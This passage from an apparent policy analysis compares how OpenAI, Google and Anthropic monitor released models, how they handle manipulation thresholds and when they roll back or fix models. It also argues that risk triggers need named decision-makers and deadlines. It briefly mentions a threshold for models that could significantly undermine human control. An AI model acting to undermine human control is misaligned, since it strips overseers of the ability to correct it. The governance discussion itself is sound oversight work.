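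The gap is larger for harmful manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand, which is plausible for influence campaigns. But its summary sets out no manipulation tiers, so staff who discovered a campaign would have no published threshold to compare it with. Google has published a manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory.

Google also considers whether another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, in which case Google's model adds less risk. This is reasonable for one company, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' models and none would restrict its own.

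Reports on individual models reveal little about monitoring if they are published only at launch. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with major releases, before there is much use to monitor. Anthropic's Risk Reports are better suited to monitoring findings because they are published on a regular schedule. The Code requires public summaries of Model Reports only if they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

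### Released models that companies changed

Developers have already changed released models or products because of what they learned from monitoring:

| Product | Source of the finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | User feedback and OpenAI's other signals | OpenAI restored the previous version |
| Gemini, 2025 | Malware on VirusTotal | Google disabled the attacker's accounts and improved its classifiers and the model |
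| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | User complaints | Anthropic reversed or fixed three changes |

OpenAI's response was the closest to a withdrawal under Measure 4.2, but it came before the Code existed. The Claude Code faults didn't concern systemic risk, but they are a useful warning about weighing sources that disagree. Users correctly reported a problem that Anthropic's tests had missed, and a clean test result should count for little if the test could not have detected the fault.

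Outsiders usually can't tell whether changes like these led to a new risk assessment. Signatories must explain each Model Report update in a changelog, but the changelog goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

### Are the triggers too vague?

In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team, writing in a personal capacity, criticises Google for not explaining who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The post also calls one new threshold "notably vague". A model reaches it when Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control, but it is unclear which tests would decide this. The post still describes the new version of the framework as an improvement, partly because it adds thresholds that apply before a risk becomes severe.

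Established risk management practice supports the demand for clearer triggers. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains, organisations normally set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyse the risk. Otherwise, a company with a popular product can adjust those criteria after it sees the results.

Developers defend leaving room for judgement. Google argues that some subjective analysis is unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, and that it can't always know in advance which safeguards a future model will need. OpenAI bases its decisions on all the available evidence because a single test is rarely enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has argued for standards that can change as best practices emerge.

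These are good reasons not to reduce every decision to a number. Nobody could have written a trigger in advance for the exact combination of logs, forum post and trial in the example. But a company can still name the people who decide and set them a deadline. A Framework could require staff to send a named committee, within five working days, any evaluator's result that contradicts the Model Report, and leave the committee to decide what the result means.
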